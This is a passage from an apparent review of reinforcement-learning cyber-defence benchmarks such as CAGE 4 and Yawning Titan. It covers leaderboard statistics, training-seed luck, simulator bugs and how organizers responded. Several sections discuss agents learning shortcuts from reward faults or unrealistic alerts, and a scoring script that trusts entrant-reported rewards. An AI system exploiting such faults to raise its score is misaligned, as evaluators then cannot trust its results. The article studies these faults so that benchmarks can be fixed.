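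The difference between two entries' scores includes the error in both, so if each score has a standard error of 6.3 points, the difference has one of √2 × 6.3, or about 8.9 points. The leaderboard's first two entries (−113.81 and −118.46) are 4.65 points apart, only about half that standard error, so chance could easily have decided their order. To reduce the 95% margin of error on the difference to 4.65 points, the organizers would have had to run each defender for about 1,400 episodes.

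These figures assume that the leading entries vary as much as KEEP does, which nobody outside the teams can check because the teams released no code. The assumption could be wrong, because the four entries above KEEP, unlike KEEP, relied on hand-written rules, and defenders with fixed rules may vary less. Chance could more easily explain the order of those four than the winner's lead over KEEP, which was 80 points, or about nine times the standard error of such a difference.

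Random error is also too small to hide the difference between a good defender and a useless one. A defender that does nothing scores −6,592.68 in CAGE 4. The error matters when researchers compare good defenders with each other, as most new papers do.

Testing two defenders on the same environment seeds removes the variation due to the scenario, but for KEEP that is about a tenth of the variance. By the same calculation, the standard error of the difference falls only from 8.9 points to 8.4.

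The errors are about five times as large against Wrecker, where a 100-episode KEEP score has a standard error of 32.4 points. H-MARL Expert's score of −842.76 was the best of six runs, which averaged −883.09. KEEP's −1,115.65 was also better than its six-run average of −1,143.49. H-MARL Expert is still clearly ahead when the averages are compared, by 260 points instead of 273.

### Running the two released defenders again

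Rice and colleagues checked both published scores with four runs of 100 episodes for each defender. The H-MARL Expert score comes from *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024), which introduced the method.

| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | −193.68 | −129.53 |
| Run 1 | −187.32 | −124.11 |
| Run 2 | −196.09 | −138.31 |
| Run 3 | −198.44 | −132.10 |
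| Run 4 | −183.51 | −130.86 |
| Average of the four runs | −191.34 | −131.34 |
| 95% interval for the average | −202.61 to −180.07 | −140.61 to −122.08 |

Both published scores fall inside their intervals, so both are reproducible in the sense that matters to most readers. The intervals are far apart, so luck in testing does not explain H-MARL Expert's lead over KEEP. Each interval is about 20 points wide, roughly four times the gap between first and second place on the leaderboard.

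The intervals cover slightly different sources of variation. All four KEEP runs used the same 100 environment seeds, so the interval reflects only the policy's sampling. For H-MARL Expert, the researchers used its developers' script, which also changed the scenarios.

The KEEP column also shows that the same defender's best and worst runs can be 14.9 points apart, even with identical weights and starting situations. In one pair of runs, the better run scored higher in 66 of the 100 episodes, which would be enough to pass a standard significance test for a real difference between two defenders.

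### Why not remove the random draws?

A policy can avoid random draws by acting greedily, which means always taking the action with the highest probability. KEEP's released policy defended much worse this way, scoring −552.22 when it acted greedily and −187.32 when it sampled on the same 100 environment seeds. Acting greedily also raised the standard deviation between episodes from 61 points to 344, because the scenario and the attacker still varied and the defense sometimes failed badly.

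Rice and colleagues do not explain the difference. One likely reason is that KEEP observes only part of the network. If an action doesn't help and the observation stays the same, a greedy policy will choose that action again, possibly for the rest of the episode, while a policy that samples will eventually take a different one. KEEP also sampled its actions throughout training, so it never had to learn a single good action for each observation. Unpredictability helped the defenders in McDonald's experiments, but it probably matters less here because the standard attacker doesn't adapt to the defender.

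A researcher who downloads KEEP and runs it greedily would therefore record a loss almost three times as large as the published one, which would make a new method look better by comparison. King and colleagues describe how KEEP's network calculates its action probabilities, but do not say whether it sampled from them or acted greedily to get its CAGE 4 result. Judging by the leaderboard score of −193.68, it almost certainly sampled.

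### A parallel test that repeats its scenarios

KEEP's repository includes its own copy of the evaluation script, which can divide the 100 episodes among several worker processes to save time. When it does, it creates one environment for each worker and gives every episode a saved copy of one of them. Because of a bug, the script never gives the copies new seeds, so all episodes that start from the same environment replay the same scenario.

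With 12 workers and no seed, a run of 100 episodes contains at most 12 different scenarios, each played eight or nine times. Setting a seed makes the test worse, even though it is usually a careful choice, because all 12 environments are then identical and the run plays one scenario 100 times.

The output looks normal, because KEEP's random draws make each replay end with a different score. The standard deviations above show how much accuracy the test loses:

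- 100 scenarios: √(21.03²/100 + 59.39²/100) = 6.3 points
- 12 scenarios: √(21.03²/12 + 59.39²/100) = 8.5 points
- One scenario: √(21.03² + 59.39²/100) = 21.9 points

Estimating the error from the spread of the 100 scores would give about six points in all three cases, but that estimate would be badly wrong in the last. With a defender that doesn't sample, the fault would be obvious because the same few scores would keep recurring.

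Rice and colleagues know of no published score that came from the parallel option. The organizers used their own script for the leaderboard, and the researchers avoided the option in their tests.

### CAGE 2 reported its errors

The CAGE 2 organizers published much more about the accuracy of their scores. Each result came from 1,000 episodes, and Kiely and colleagues give a 95% interval for every result against the two active attackers. Rice and colleagues report that the leaderboard also stated the seed.

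King and colleagues list the winner's total as −54.57 ± 0.43 and the runner-up's as −56.90 ± 0.59, and these margins agree with the intervals for the separate results. The totals differ by 2.33 points, with a 95% margin of √(0.43² + 0.59²), or about 0.7, so the winner's lead is too large to put down to luck in the test episodes. Second and fifth place differ by only 0.56 points, with a margin of about 0.9, so the order from second to fifth is uncertain.

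Computing time may explain why CAGE 4 used fewer episodes. TTCP required every submission to finish its 100 episodes within three hours, and a submission that took the full three hours would need 30 hours for 1,000 episodes. Reporting the spread would have required no extra computation, however, because the evaluation script already calculates it.

### Luck in training

Even the CAGE 2 intervals don't account for chance differences between training runs. Bates and colleagues addressed this by training the winning method 15 times, but CAGE 4 takes much longer to simulate, so few researchers can do that many runs.

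Reinforcement learning researchers raised this concern several years before CAGE 4. According to Rice and colleagues, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) showed that results on standard tests depended on seeds, details of the code and which runs researchers chose to report. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) showed that conclusions from a handful of runs can reverse once researchers calculate confidence intervals.

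KEEP's released training program makes luck in training hard to study, because nobody can repeat a run exactly. Rice and colleagues found three problems in how it handles random draws and episodes:

- It never seeds the worker processes that play the training episodes. Two runs with identical settings diverge from their first updates.
- It creates 25 environments from one seed and starts every update from copies of them. Every training episode therefore begins with the same network layout.
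- It generates 25 episodes for each update, but its memory has one slot for each of the five agents when it needs one for each episode. The program learns from the first five episodes and discards the other 20.

There is only weak evidence that training on a single layout does harm, though it looks like the most serious problem because the official test varies the layout from episode to episode. Rice and colleagues trained one KEEP defender on a single layout and another on fresh layouts, using the same training seed. The single-layout version was ahead at four checkpoints, then finished 70 points behind. But this is one pair of runs, and each version's score moved by similar amounts between checkpoints. KEEP's graph design may also protect it from relying on a single layout, because it can't tie what it learns to a machine's position in a list.

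The effect of discarding episodes is also unclear. When the researchers let the program learn from all 25 episodes, one seed finished 62 points better after the same total experience, and another showed no clear change.

### Three training runs, three results

For the main experiment, Rice and colleagues seeded the workers and gave every update a fresh layout. They kept five episodes per update so that each update involved as much learning as in the released program. They then trained three KEEP defenders for 2,000 updates, the point at which scores stop improving, according to a comment in the program. They chose which seeds to continue before they had seen most of the early scores, so they couldn't pick flattering ones.

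The table shows each defender's average score over four 100-episode tests. The last column compares that average with the released weights' average of −191.34.

| Training run | Average score | 95% interval | Difference from released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −316.72 | −339.08 to −294.35 | −125.4 |
| Second | −218.71 | −234.04 to −203.38 | −27.4 |
| Third | −189.97 | −192.39 to −187.56 | +1.4 |

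The best and worst runs are 126.7 points apart, although they used the same code and settings. That is about twice the gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert. The intervals are much narrower than the spread between the runs because they cover only luck in testing.

Some of the spread may reflect how quickly each defender learned. The first and third were still improving when training stopped, so a longer experiment might have brought them closer together. Three runs are too few to show how often a run goes as badly as the first.

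### What this says about the released weights

In the third run, the repaired program matched the released score within 2,000 updates, so the released result can be explained without something like a hidden technique or much longer training.

The experiment can't show how KEEP's developers produced the released weights. Nothing in the repository connects the weights to a particular run of the training program, and by default the program builds a slightly smaller network than the released one. It is also unclear how long the original training lasted. The text of King and colleagues' paper gives 100,000 episodes for the CAGE 2 models and says that the CAGE 4 agents used the same configuration, but its list of settings gives one million for both challenges. The developers may have trained KEEP once, or several times and kept the best result, and three new runs with repaired code can't distinguish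 between these possibilities.

Four repeated tests confirmed the score of the released KEEP weights, but the score of KEEP as a method is still uncertain. If a new method beats the released KEEP by 50 points after one training run, the new method may be better, or its developers may have had a luckier run.

Luck also affects the result of training a finished defender further. Rice and colleagues continued KEEP's training three times against the milder version of Wrecker with a 32% preference for captured machines. Compared with the released weights, the new versions scored 52.1 points lower, 69.8 points higher and 124.2 points lower, averaged over three tests each. All the tests of a given version agreed on whether it had improved, so luck in testing doesn't explain why one version got better and two got worse. A team that did only one run could have concluded that the extra training helped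 or that it did serious harm, depending on the seed.

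## Do other simulators and real-machine test networks have the same problems?

Yes, they have similar problems. Developers have documented faults in the rewards, actions and seeding of two other simulators. A team that tested defenders on real operating systems ran into broken attacks, failed commands and missing alerts. None of these groups reports fixing a fault and rerunning the same agents to measure how their scores changed.

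### Faults in Yawning Titan and NetSecGame

Yawning Titan is an abstract simulator from Dstl, the British government's defense laboratory, in which the defender (blue) protects a graph of connected nodes. NetSecGame, from the Stratosphere Laboratory in Prague, supports both attackers and defenders. The table draws on Dstl's release notes (*Yawning-Titan v2.0.1*) and issue tracker, and on Stratosphere IPS's announcement (*NetSecGame v0.2.0*).

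| Simulator | Fault | Reported by | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yawning Titan | Blue got the wrong reward for reaching the last step | A user, john-cardiff | Fixed in version 1.1.0 |
| Yawning Titan | The simulator may misreport which nodes are isolated | A user, tommypurves | Still open in May 2024 |
| NetSecGame | A false alarm could earn a defender points instead of losing them | Not stated | Fixed in version 0.2.0 |
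| NetSecGame | The simulator could misread the address that an agent wanted to block | Not stated | Fixed in version 0.2.0 |
| NetSecGame | The server ignored malformed actions without an error | Not stated | Fixed in version 0.2.0 |
| NetSecGame | Nobody could replay an episode exactly if its network was randomized | Not stated | Fixed in version 0.2.0 |

Neither set of release notes mentions rerunning an experiment after a fix.

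The false-alarm reward is the most likely of these to have created a shortcut. If blocking a benign machine raises the score, training will teach a defender to do it. Someone would soon notice an agent that blocked everything because the reward was large, but a small reward might only make the agent look overcautious. Stratosphere IPS does not report that any agent learned this behavior.

The wrong reward in Yawning Titan may have affected few experiments. Dstl's reference page *yawning_titan.game_modes.components.rewards.Rewards* lists that reward as a setting with a default of zero, although a scenario can use another value. The isolation fault could matter more, if the user was right about it. Version 1.1.0 added each node's isolation status to the blue agent's observation, so an error in that status could reach the agent directly.

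Another open issue describes a scripted Yawning Titan attacker that crashes the program. A crash is easier to deal with than a silent fault because it produces no score to misread.

### Missing features, changed rules and silence

Microsoft's simulator, CyberBattleSim, had no way to judge a defender's actions. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim* added a trainable defender in 2023 and gave it the negative of the attacker's last reward. This is a reasonable starting point, but it ties the defender's score to the attacker's skill, so the defender looks good when a weak attacker earns little.

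Version 2.0.0 of PrimAITE, another simulator that Dstl supported, changed both the actions an agent can take and the observations it receives. For example, an agent can now choose where a new rule goes in a firewall's list. These changes are not faults, but scores from before and after them come from different tasks.

This comparison leaves out the issue trackers of CyberBattleSim, PrimAITE, CSLE, the CAGE 3 drone scenario and two other simulators, NASim and Cyberwheel. Any of these trackers may list more faults. Ecosyste.ms counted 14 open issues for CyberBattleSim in March 2025, but that count does not separate bugs from feature requests.

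An empty issue tracker would be weak evidence of sound code, because someone has to notice a fault, recognize it as one and report it. Rice and colleagues found two defects in KEEP's repository, where nobody had filed an issue. Yawning Titan and NetSecGame may appear here simply because their developers keep good release notes.

### Break-ins that the score misses

Yawning Titan's design also creates an artifact. In the standard order, red moves in each step, then blue, and then the simulator calculates the reward and the observation. If red takes over a node and blue restores it in the same step, neither the reward nor the observation shows the break-in. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) describes this problem and studies it in Yawning Titan and MiniCAGE.

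They propose a fuller count, the largest number of nodes that red holds at any point in the step:

score = max(nodes held during the step, nodes held at the end)

A lower count is better. If red holds three nodes after its move and blue then restores one, the usual count is two and the fuller count is three.

In the Yawning Titan experiments, red attacks on 90% of steps and always succeeds. When red moves first, the best possible defender restores each node immediately after red takes it. The usual count of compromised nodes is then always zero, even though red keeps taking nodes, while the fuller count averages 0.9.

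The researchers also varied the order of moves. They trained 25 agents for each combination of order, reward and network size, from 2 to 50 nodes. The table shows the average fuller count for two of the rewards, in the runs where blue could also place decoys.

| Reward used in training | Red moves first | Blue moves first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if red holds no nodes, −1 if red holds them all | 0.90 | 0.61 | 4.50 |
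| −1 for each node red holds, plus penalties for actions | 5.65 | 3.99 | 13.24 |

These results do not show that agents learned to rely on the order of moves, because each agent trained and tested under the same order. Random order makes the game harder because red sometimes moves twice before blue can respond. In the 50-node network, a good defense still existed under random order, but training often failed to find it. The best agent trained with the first reward scored 0.94, while the average was 18.04. To test for a shortcut, researchers would have to train agents in a fixed order and score them in a random one.

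Bates and colleagues expect the fuller count to change the ranking of agents in several settings, and they recommend re-evaluating earlier results where possible. Their experiments use newly trained agents, so the effect on published rankings is still unknown.

### Alerts that no real sensor could give

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates et al., 2026) summarizes a November 2025 workshop of 25 specialists. Participants repeatedly complained about "magic" observations, which give the defender facts that no monitoring tool could reliably supply, such as whether a machine is compromised. These complaints are expert opinion rather than measurements.

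Some simulators are designed to avoid such observations. *Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents* (Oesch, Chaulagain and colleagues) describes one, Cyberwheel, in which red's actions pass through simulated detectors that can miss an attack, add noise or raise a false alarm.

The simulator in CSLE, a research platform for training security agents, draws its alerts from measurements. *The Cyber Security Learning Environment (CSLE)* (2026) describes how the developers ran a copy of the target network on real software and recorded alerts and login attempts every 30 seconds, collecting 21,000 samples, or about 175 hours of data. The measurements make the alerts more realistic, but the developers still had to choose some of the other rules. In one scenario, for example, an intrusion begins with a probability of 1% at each step.

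### Testing defenders on real software

A cyber range is an emulated network built for practicing attack and defense. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested defenders on a range belonging to the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The network had 37 machines, and some episodes included simulated office workers. An automated tool called Lore attacked the network for two hours per episode, either taking a direct route to the payroll server or exploring more widely.

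The defender received new alerts every 30 seconds. It could power off a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network. At each step, it lost points for machines that red controlled and for machines that the defender itself had disabled. Powering off one office computer at the start would lose 5 points per step, or about 1,200 over the episode.

The team ran 134 episodes with four automated defenders. Two had learned in a simulator, one with perfect alerts and the other with 1% false alerts and 1% missed ones. The third followed a simple rule of acting against every alert, and the fourth did nothing. Five people with experience in log analysis also tried the task. The table shows the mean scores with simulated workers present.

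| Defender | Direct attacker | Exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −2,883 | −10,875 |
| Simple rule | −9,525 | −12,157 |
| Learned with perfect alerts | −13,205 | −14,270 |
| Learned with noisy alerts | −5,812 | −8,597 |
| People | −2,956 | −2,875 |

Against the direct attacker, a defender that did nothing outperformed every other automated defender and did about as well as the human defenders. Disabling machines carried a large penalty, and this attacker took over few valuable ones.

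Perfect alerts in training, a simulator artifact, led one of the two learned defenders to shut down far too much. It had never encountered a false alert in training, but with simulated workers present, the range produced them at an average rate of 3.3% per time step for each type of attack step. Against the direct attacker, this defender lost 11,770 points through its own defensive actions, compared with 4,157 for the defender trained with noise. Its losses from the attack itself were only 220 points lower.

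This is closer to direct evidence of a learned shortcut than anything for CAGE 2, although the cause is a simplification rather than a coding error. Trusting every alert works well only where alerts are always right. However, the comparison appears to involve only one trained policy of each kind, so luck in training could explain part of the gap. The paper also gives no simulator scores for the two policies, so it does not show how much trusting every alert helped during training.

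### An attacker that stopped attacking

The range also had faults, which Nyberg and colleagues list in an appendix so that others can avoid them. In the most serious one, the attacker, Lore, malfunctioned for several rounds and achieved little. The team was running only the learned defenders and the simple rule at the time, so it credited them with blocking the attack. It found the mistake when it compared them with the defender that does nothing, which is very hard to beat when the attacker isn't working.

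To address this, the team used the first time slot of each day as a calibration round. Lore attacked the network with no defender present, and the team checked that the attacks succeeded. The paper does not say whether the team discarded the earlier rounds.

Defensive commands also failed without anyone noticing, for example when the monitoring system's event queue was full. The team had assumed that every command worked, so its scoring deducted points as soon as the defender sent one, much as CAGE 4 deducts points for a Restore that never starts. The software also removed the targeted machine from the defender's view of the network. A defender could lose points for an outage that never happened while red still controlled the machine. If the machine later raised an alert, it reappeared for one step, giving the defender a brief second chance. The team would have preferred to confirm each command,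 but a machine that has just powered off cannot send a confirmation.

The team found and dealt with several other problems:

- Removing a compromised user account broke the machine, because Lore mostly took over the root account. The team dropped this action.
- Blocking a machine's traffic also cut off its alerts, so the defender could no longer see what happened on it. The team changed the block to let alerts through.
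- Simulated workers turned machines back on after the defender had shut them down. The team took this ability away from them.
- A technical mishap wiped the whole network. The backups lacked some recent additions, which the team restored by hand.

### What the calibration round could not catch

Two further faults lasted for the entire evaluation. The machine where Lore started was supposed to run monitoring software but did not, so the defender could neither see activity there nor act on it. The defender also could never shut the attacker out completely on the range, although it could in the training simulator.

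The other fault was in the program that translated alerts for the automated defenders. It never recognized the attacker's connections to other parts of the network, so the defenders missed all of them.

A round without a defender cannot reveal either fault, because it only checks whether the attack works. The team could have caught both by also carrying out known attack steps on each machine and confirming that the right alerts reached the defender.

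All the automated defenders faced these faults, so the comparison among them is more reliable than their absolute scores. The comparison with human defenders is less reliable because the humans read alerts on the monitoring system's own dashboard, where the translation fault probably did not affect them. That fault may explain a little of the humans' advantage, but the automated defenders' main weakness was acting on false alarms.

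Real software can also produce unusual data. Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) recorded traffic on an emulated network to train a program that detects attacks (*Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence*). In one of their four datasets, browsers kept trying to send usage data to an outside service whose address the internal name server could not find. These failed lookups made up about 216,000 of the 238,000 traffic flows. The researchers report that detection collapsed when they moved a detector between datasets with such different traffic. Their program only labels traffic, but its mistakes would also affect a defender that relied on its alerts.

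### Moving an attacker between simulators

If agents depend on the quirks of one simulator, they should do worse in another. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) tested this in *Crossing the Cyber Divide* by training attackers, not defenders, in Cyberwheel and running them in other simulators without further training.

An attacker cannot move directly from one simulator to another, because each has its own observations and actions. The researchers therefore wrote a translator that describes each machine by how far the attack on it has progressed, and turns the attacker's choices into actions the new simulator accepts. Some attackers also used an encoder, a small neural network trained to make observations from the two simulators look alike.

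The test in NetSecGame used three seeds with 500 episodes each, and gave the attacker at most 25 steps to win.

| Method | Wins in Cyberwheel | Wins in NetSecGame |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Not tested | 0.2% |
| No translator | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Translator | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Translator and encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% |

The attacker's win rate was 51.7 percentage points lower in NetSecGame than in Cyberwheel with the translator alone, and 15.3 points lower with the encoder. The gap shrank because the attacker using the encoder did much worse in Cyberwheel and no better in NetSecGame. The researchers still treat the smaller gap as a sign that the encoder avoids reliance on Cyberwheel.

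In CyberBattleSim, the attacker had to capture eight machines. It won none of its episodes with the translator alone and all 20 with the encoder added. Without the encoder, the same position in the observation meant different things in the two simulators, and the attacker did almost nothing. The 0% result therefore reflects a mismatch in data formats and is not evidence of a fault in either simulator. The translator may account for part of the 100% result, because it cycles through possible vulnerabilities itself at one stage of the attack.

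Saika and colleagues attribute the 51.7-point drop to heavy reliance on Cyberwheel's structure. They may be right, but NetSecGame also gives an attacker more types of action and requires it to explore the network before it can do damage. As with KEEP and Wrecker, separating the effect of that reliance from the effect of different rules would require the score of an agent trained in NetSecGame, which the results do not include. Even with that score, the researchers would have to change one simulator feature at a time to trace the loss to a particular artifact.

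*ARENA* (2026) proposes a more controlled test for defenders based on language models. It lets researchers independently vary the attacker, the network, the software that runs the agent and the checks on the agent's behavior. It attributes each failure to one of four causes: schema, grounding, budget or policy, with no separate category for faults in the test platform.

There is even less evidence that agents transfer to real machines. Saika and colleagues found that their attackers chose a fairly similar mix of actions to an attacker built for an emulated network. This comparison does not measure success, and they left full tests on emulated machines for later. Hicks and colleagues cite a British project that moved a defensive agent from PrimAITE to a system of virtual machines and physical hardware. The project had some success, after a major engineering effort to deal with differences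 between the two.

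## How are faults found, and why are some left in place?

Researchers have found faults in cyber defense gyms by at least six methods, each of which misses some kinds of fault. Competition organizers may leave a known fault in place because repairing it can make old and new scores impossible to compare. The CAGE organizers patched CAGE 2 after its deadline but left the known problems in CAGE 4. Most of the CAGE 4 faults, however, remain because nobody appears to have reported them.

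### Six methods and what they miss

| Method | A fault or effect it revealed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare scores before and after an update | The winning CAGE 2 method scored almost five points worse after the August 2022 patches | Faults in both versions, and changes smaller than the random error |
| Rewrite the simulator | The Alan Turing Institute's team reported six CAGE 2 faults alongside its repaired copy and MiniCAGE | Mistakes that the new program copies from the old one |
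| Read the code against its documentation | CAGE 4's reward tables omit the Restore charge | Mistakes that the code and the documentation share |
| Record the network's true state beside each action | Nearly all of the CAGE 2 winner's Removes could not have evicted anyone | Anything that the recorder leaves out or saves at the wrong moment |
| Run the same policy twice | KEEP scored −196.5 and then −181 on the same environment seeds | Faults that affect every run in the same way |
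| Switch off one component | H-MARL Expert lost 146 points without the check that makes it wait | Faults in components that nobody thought to test |

Comparing scores can reveal a fault only if the test is precise enough to detect the change. Each CAGE 2 result came from 1,000 episodes, so a five-point loss was clear. For KEEP in CAGE 4, the difference between two 100-episode averages has a 95% margin of error of about 17 points, so a smaller change could be due to chance. Even a clear change doesn't show where the fault is. Bates and colleagues knew which two faults the maintainers had patched, so they already had a likely cause for the change they measured.

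Programmers who rewrite a simulator have to work out what every action does, but they must also decide which of the old program's oddities to copy. The Turing Institute team tested MiniCAGE with three scripted defenders, so the test could reveal only differences that those defenders triggered. The team evidently did not consider its list of CAGE 2 bugs complete, because it asked other users to report more.

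Recording the true state can introduce new errors. Rice and colleagues measured how often KEEP restored a machine that red really held. They first used the network's state saved after each step, when a successful Restore had already removed red. Every successful Restore looked unnecessary, and KEEP appeared to be right in less than 1% of cases. When they used the state from one step earlier, the figure rose to 45.6%.

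The result was suspiciously low, but a second error in the same study was easier to overlook. To check whether the simulator had carried out a supervisor's directive, the researchers initially searched too many steps for a matching action, so they counted some later actions that the agent had chosen itself. This overstated the share of directives carried out by four percentage points for KEEP and five for H-MARL Expert.

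Tests with a known answer can catch such mistakes. Rice and colleagues ran one defender that always chose Sleep, one that always chose Monitor and one that alternated between Sleep and Analyse. None of these actions changes the network, so all three defenders should get the same score, and all three scored −6,592.68. The calibration rounds on the Swedish test network also had a known answer, since an attack with no defender present should succeed.

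These methods mostly look for errors in the simulator, but a search for shortcuts could also start with the agent. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, advises people who evaluate AI agents to search proactively for cheating. In a cyber defense gym, they could search recorded episodes for actions that raise the score without protecting anything. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, where they compared the CAGE 2 winner's actions with the state of each machine. But they were trying to explain the agent's behavior and did not test whether any of it depended on a fault.

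### Why CAGE 4's records made its faults hard to see

The official CAGE 4 evaluation script saves completed actions, observations and episode totals. It does not save the reward at each step, the mission phase, the true network state, or any directive that the simulator discarded, all of which an auditor would need.

Suppose an episode ends with a score of −290 and the record shows 77 completed Restores. A reader who knows about the Restore penalty can attribute 77 of the lost points to it. If the defender also sent 100 Restores while its agents were busy, those lost another 100 points, but the record shows them as Sleep. The reader would probably blame those 100 points on red or on users who could not work.

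Saving the reward at each step would only partly solve this, because the code that passes rewards to the defender adds the Restore penalty to the other penalties and returns a single number. CybORG's get_reward_breakdown function should split the reward by machine, but calling it raises an error. KEEP's copy of the evaluation script writes no record at all when run from the command line, because nothing in the script turns recording on.

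Rice and colleagues think these gaps explain why the faults went unreported for so long. That is plausible for the size of the effects, which nobody could calculate from the official records, but less convincing for the faults themselves. Anyone who runs the simulator can see the reward after each step, and a user had already pointed out in 2024 that Restore was the only blue action with a cost. Better records would have made it more likely that someone found the faults by accident, but users could always have tested for them deliberately.

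### How the organizers responded

CAGE 2 closed in July 2022 with 20 submissions, according to the Defence Science and Technology Group. The maintainers patched the environment about a month later, so no entrant had to deal with a change during the competition, but later results came from two different versions.

For CAGE 4, TTCP scheduled debugging from February 20 to March 29, 2024. It promised not to change the code after that until May 10 "unless it is absolutely necessary", which gave entrants six weeks to train on a stable simulator.

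Rice and colleagues searched the public issue tracker, where users report problems, in October 2026. These are the reports closest to the faults they found:

| Issue | What the user reported or asked | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | What an action's success status means when one action ends as another starts | The challenge lead explained that the simulator ignores extra actions while a blue agent is busy; closed in April 2024 |
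| 40 | The simulator does not charge for Restore when it runs the blue agents itself | The maintainers would probably leave the code unchanged and update the documentation; closed on May 1, 2024 |
| 47 | Setting a seed does not reach some of the random number generators | No reply |
| 50 | An invalid action costs as much as the action the agent asked for | No reply since February 2025 |
| 52 | The evaluation script adds up rewards reported by the entrant's own code, which could alter them | No reply |

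Issue 32 shows that the organizers intended the simulator to discard early actions, but not that they intended to penalize a discarded Restore. The user had asked how to read a status message, and the reply answered that question. Rice and colleagues found no earlier report of this penalty or of the other five defects in their audit.

Issue 40 is the clearest case of organizers knowingly leaving a problem in place. They reasoned that changing the rewards would make it impossible to compare agents after the challenge. They closed the issue nine days before the deadline, when a change would also have given entrants little time to retrain.

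Updating the documentation would have carried no such risk, but the reward tables still omitted the Restore penalty in the October 2025 version that Rice and colleagues audited. According to TTCP's page, the tables show all the rewards, so a careful reader would have no reason to look for another.

Later issues probably went unanswered more because of limited maintenance than because of a decision to keep the code stable. An early copy of the CAGE Challenge issue tracker shows two open issues, from March and May 2024, and by October 2026 there were eleven. The project still received some updates, since the audited version is eight months newer than issue 50. The tracker may not include every reported error, because TTCP asked entrants to report errors on a separate competition forum.

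Issue 52 would help a dishonest entrant rather than a learning agent. An entrant could write code that reports a better reward than the simulator calculated, and the official script would accept it. TTCP could remove the entry under its rule against unfair advantages, but only if someone noticed. Rice and colleagues do not report that any entrant has exploited Issue 52.

### The case for freezing and the case for fixing

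Organizers have a strong reason to freeze the code during a competition. Training KEEP once takes days of computing time, so a late repair would favor teams with enough computing time to train again. Even a correct repair could lower the score of a defender that had adapted to the old behavior.

After the deadline, the main argument for freezing the simulator is that new defenders need old scores for comparison. None of the four entries that finished above KEEP has public code or weights, so outsiders can't rerun them on a repaired simulator. The organizers might be able to rerun them, because entrants uploaded working agents for scoring, but only if the files still exist and the old software still runs.

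The argument for fixing faults is that frozen code can preserve unfair comparisons. A fault that lowers every score by the same amount does not affect the ranking, but the penalty for discarded Restores depends on whether a defender waits. KEEP and H-MARL Expert are 50.89 points apart with their checks switched on and 4.49 points apart with them switched off. Two defenders that protect the network equally well could therefore have very different leaderboard scores because only one checks whether it is busy.

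Delay also makes a repair more disruptive. Each new paper adds scores from the old version, which gives the next researcher another reason to keep using it. Some developers have avoided the problem by starting again. According to Hicks and colleagues, the developers of Cyberwheel tried to extend CAGE 2 but ran into six problems, including unused code and a network that was hard to reconfigure, so they built their own simulator instead. They could then choose a better design, but Cyberwheel scores can't be compared with CAGE scores.

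Whether a repair would invalidate comparisons depends on what it changes. Rice and colleagues propose seven changes to the challenge's code and documentation. Nobody has measured the effects of these changes, but most of the effects can be worked out from the code.

| Proposed change | Likely effect on existing scores |
|---|---|
| List the Restore charge in the reward tables | None |
| Save the reward and true state at each step | None |
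| Repair the reward breakdown | None |
| Seed the policy's random draws | No change on average, but runs become repeatable |
| Charge only for actions that the simulator accepts | None for defenders that wait, and higher scores for those that send early Restores |
| Add the busy status to the documented observation | Existing policies that use this observation would need an adapter or retraining |
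| Return an error when an agent acts too early | Probably none for defenders that wait, but others might respond to the error differently |

The organizers could make the first four changes without giving up comparability. However, according to another open issue, number 45, collecting the network's state for the reward calculation already takes up most of each step's running time, and saving more of that state could slow the evaluation further.

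The last three changes would change the test for at least some defenders. They also interact with other faults. For example, if the simulator began to reject early Restores as invalid actions, it would still deduct a point for each one because of the problem in issue 50, so the organizers would have to change that penalty at the same time.

### Numbered versions

Numbered versions are a compromise between freezing a simulator and fixing it. The organizers would keep the old simulator available under a fixed number, release the repaired one under a new number, and give each its own leaderboard. Researchers would state in each new paper which version they used.

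Version numbers prevent confusion, but they don't show how a score on one version relates to a score on the other. For that, someone has to run the same defenders on both. There are two ways to do this, and they answer different questions:

- Running the released policies unchanged shows how the repair affects defenders that already exist. It is fairly cheap, because it needs no new training.
- Training the same method again on the repaired version shows what a new defender can achieve there. It costs much more, because luck in training means that one run is not enough.

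Bates and colleagues did the second for the CAGE 2 winner. Their work is the closest thing CAGE has to this system, but it covers only one of the 20 submissions.

A researcher could start with CybORG++ by scoring the winning CAGE 2 defender, which is open source, on the competition version, the August 2022 version and the repaired version from CybORG++, provided all three still accept the same observations and actions. Ecosyste.ms reproduces the project's description of the repaired code as "compatible with the CAGE 2 challenge", which suggests that old defenders could run on it with little or no conversion.

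A new version would not replace every old score. If a team never released its defender and the organizers no longer have it, the defender's score stays on the old leaderboard. Readers could still treat that score as a record of the competition, but they couldn't use it to judge a defender trained on the repaired code.

### What the 2025 workshop recommended

Finding faults before a competition starts would avoid much of this conflict. A workshop that Hicks and colleagues held in November 2025 produced advice on how to do that. The 25 participants answered questions individually in writing, then discussed their answers as a group. Writing first probably kept a few confident speakers from setting the agenda. The organizers did not attribute comments to individuals, which encouraged candor but prevents readers from checking how much experience the person behind a recommendation had.

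The participants' main concern about simple simulators was that agents would learn from artifacts and then behave unpredictably on a real network. Their paper recommends running real software in virtual machines or containers where possible. If developers choose a simpler simulator for speed, they should check it against a more realistic system in four respects:

- whether the defender receives the same observations
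- whether the same actions are possible
- whether actions change the network in the same way
- whether the rewards match what success and failure would look like in practice

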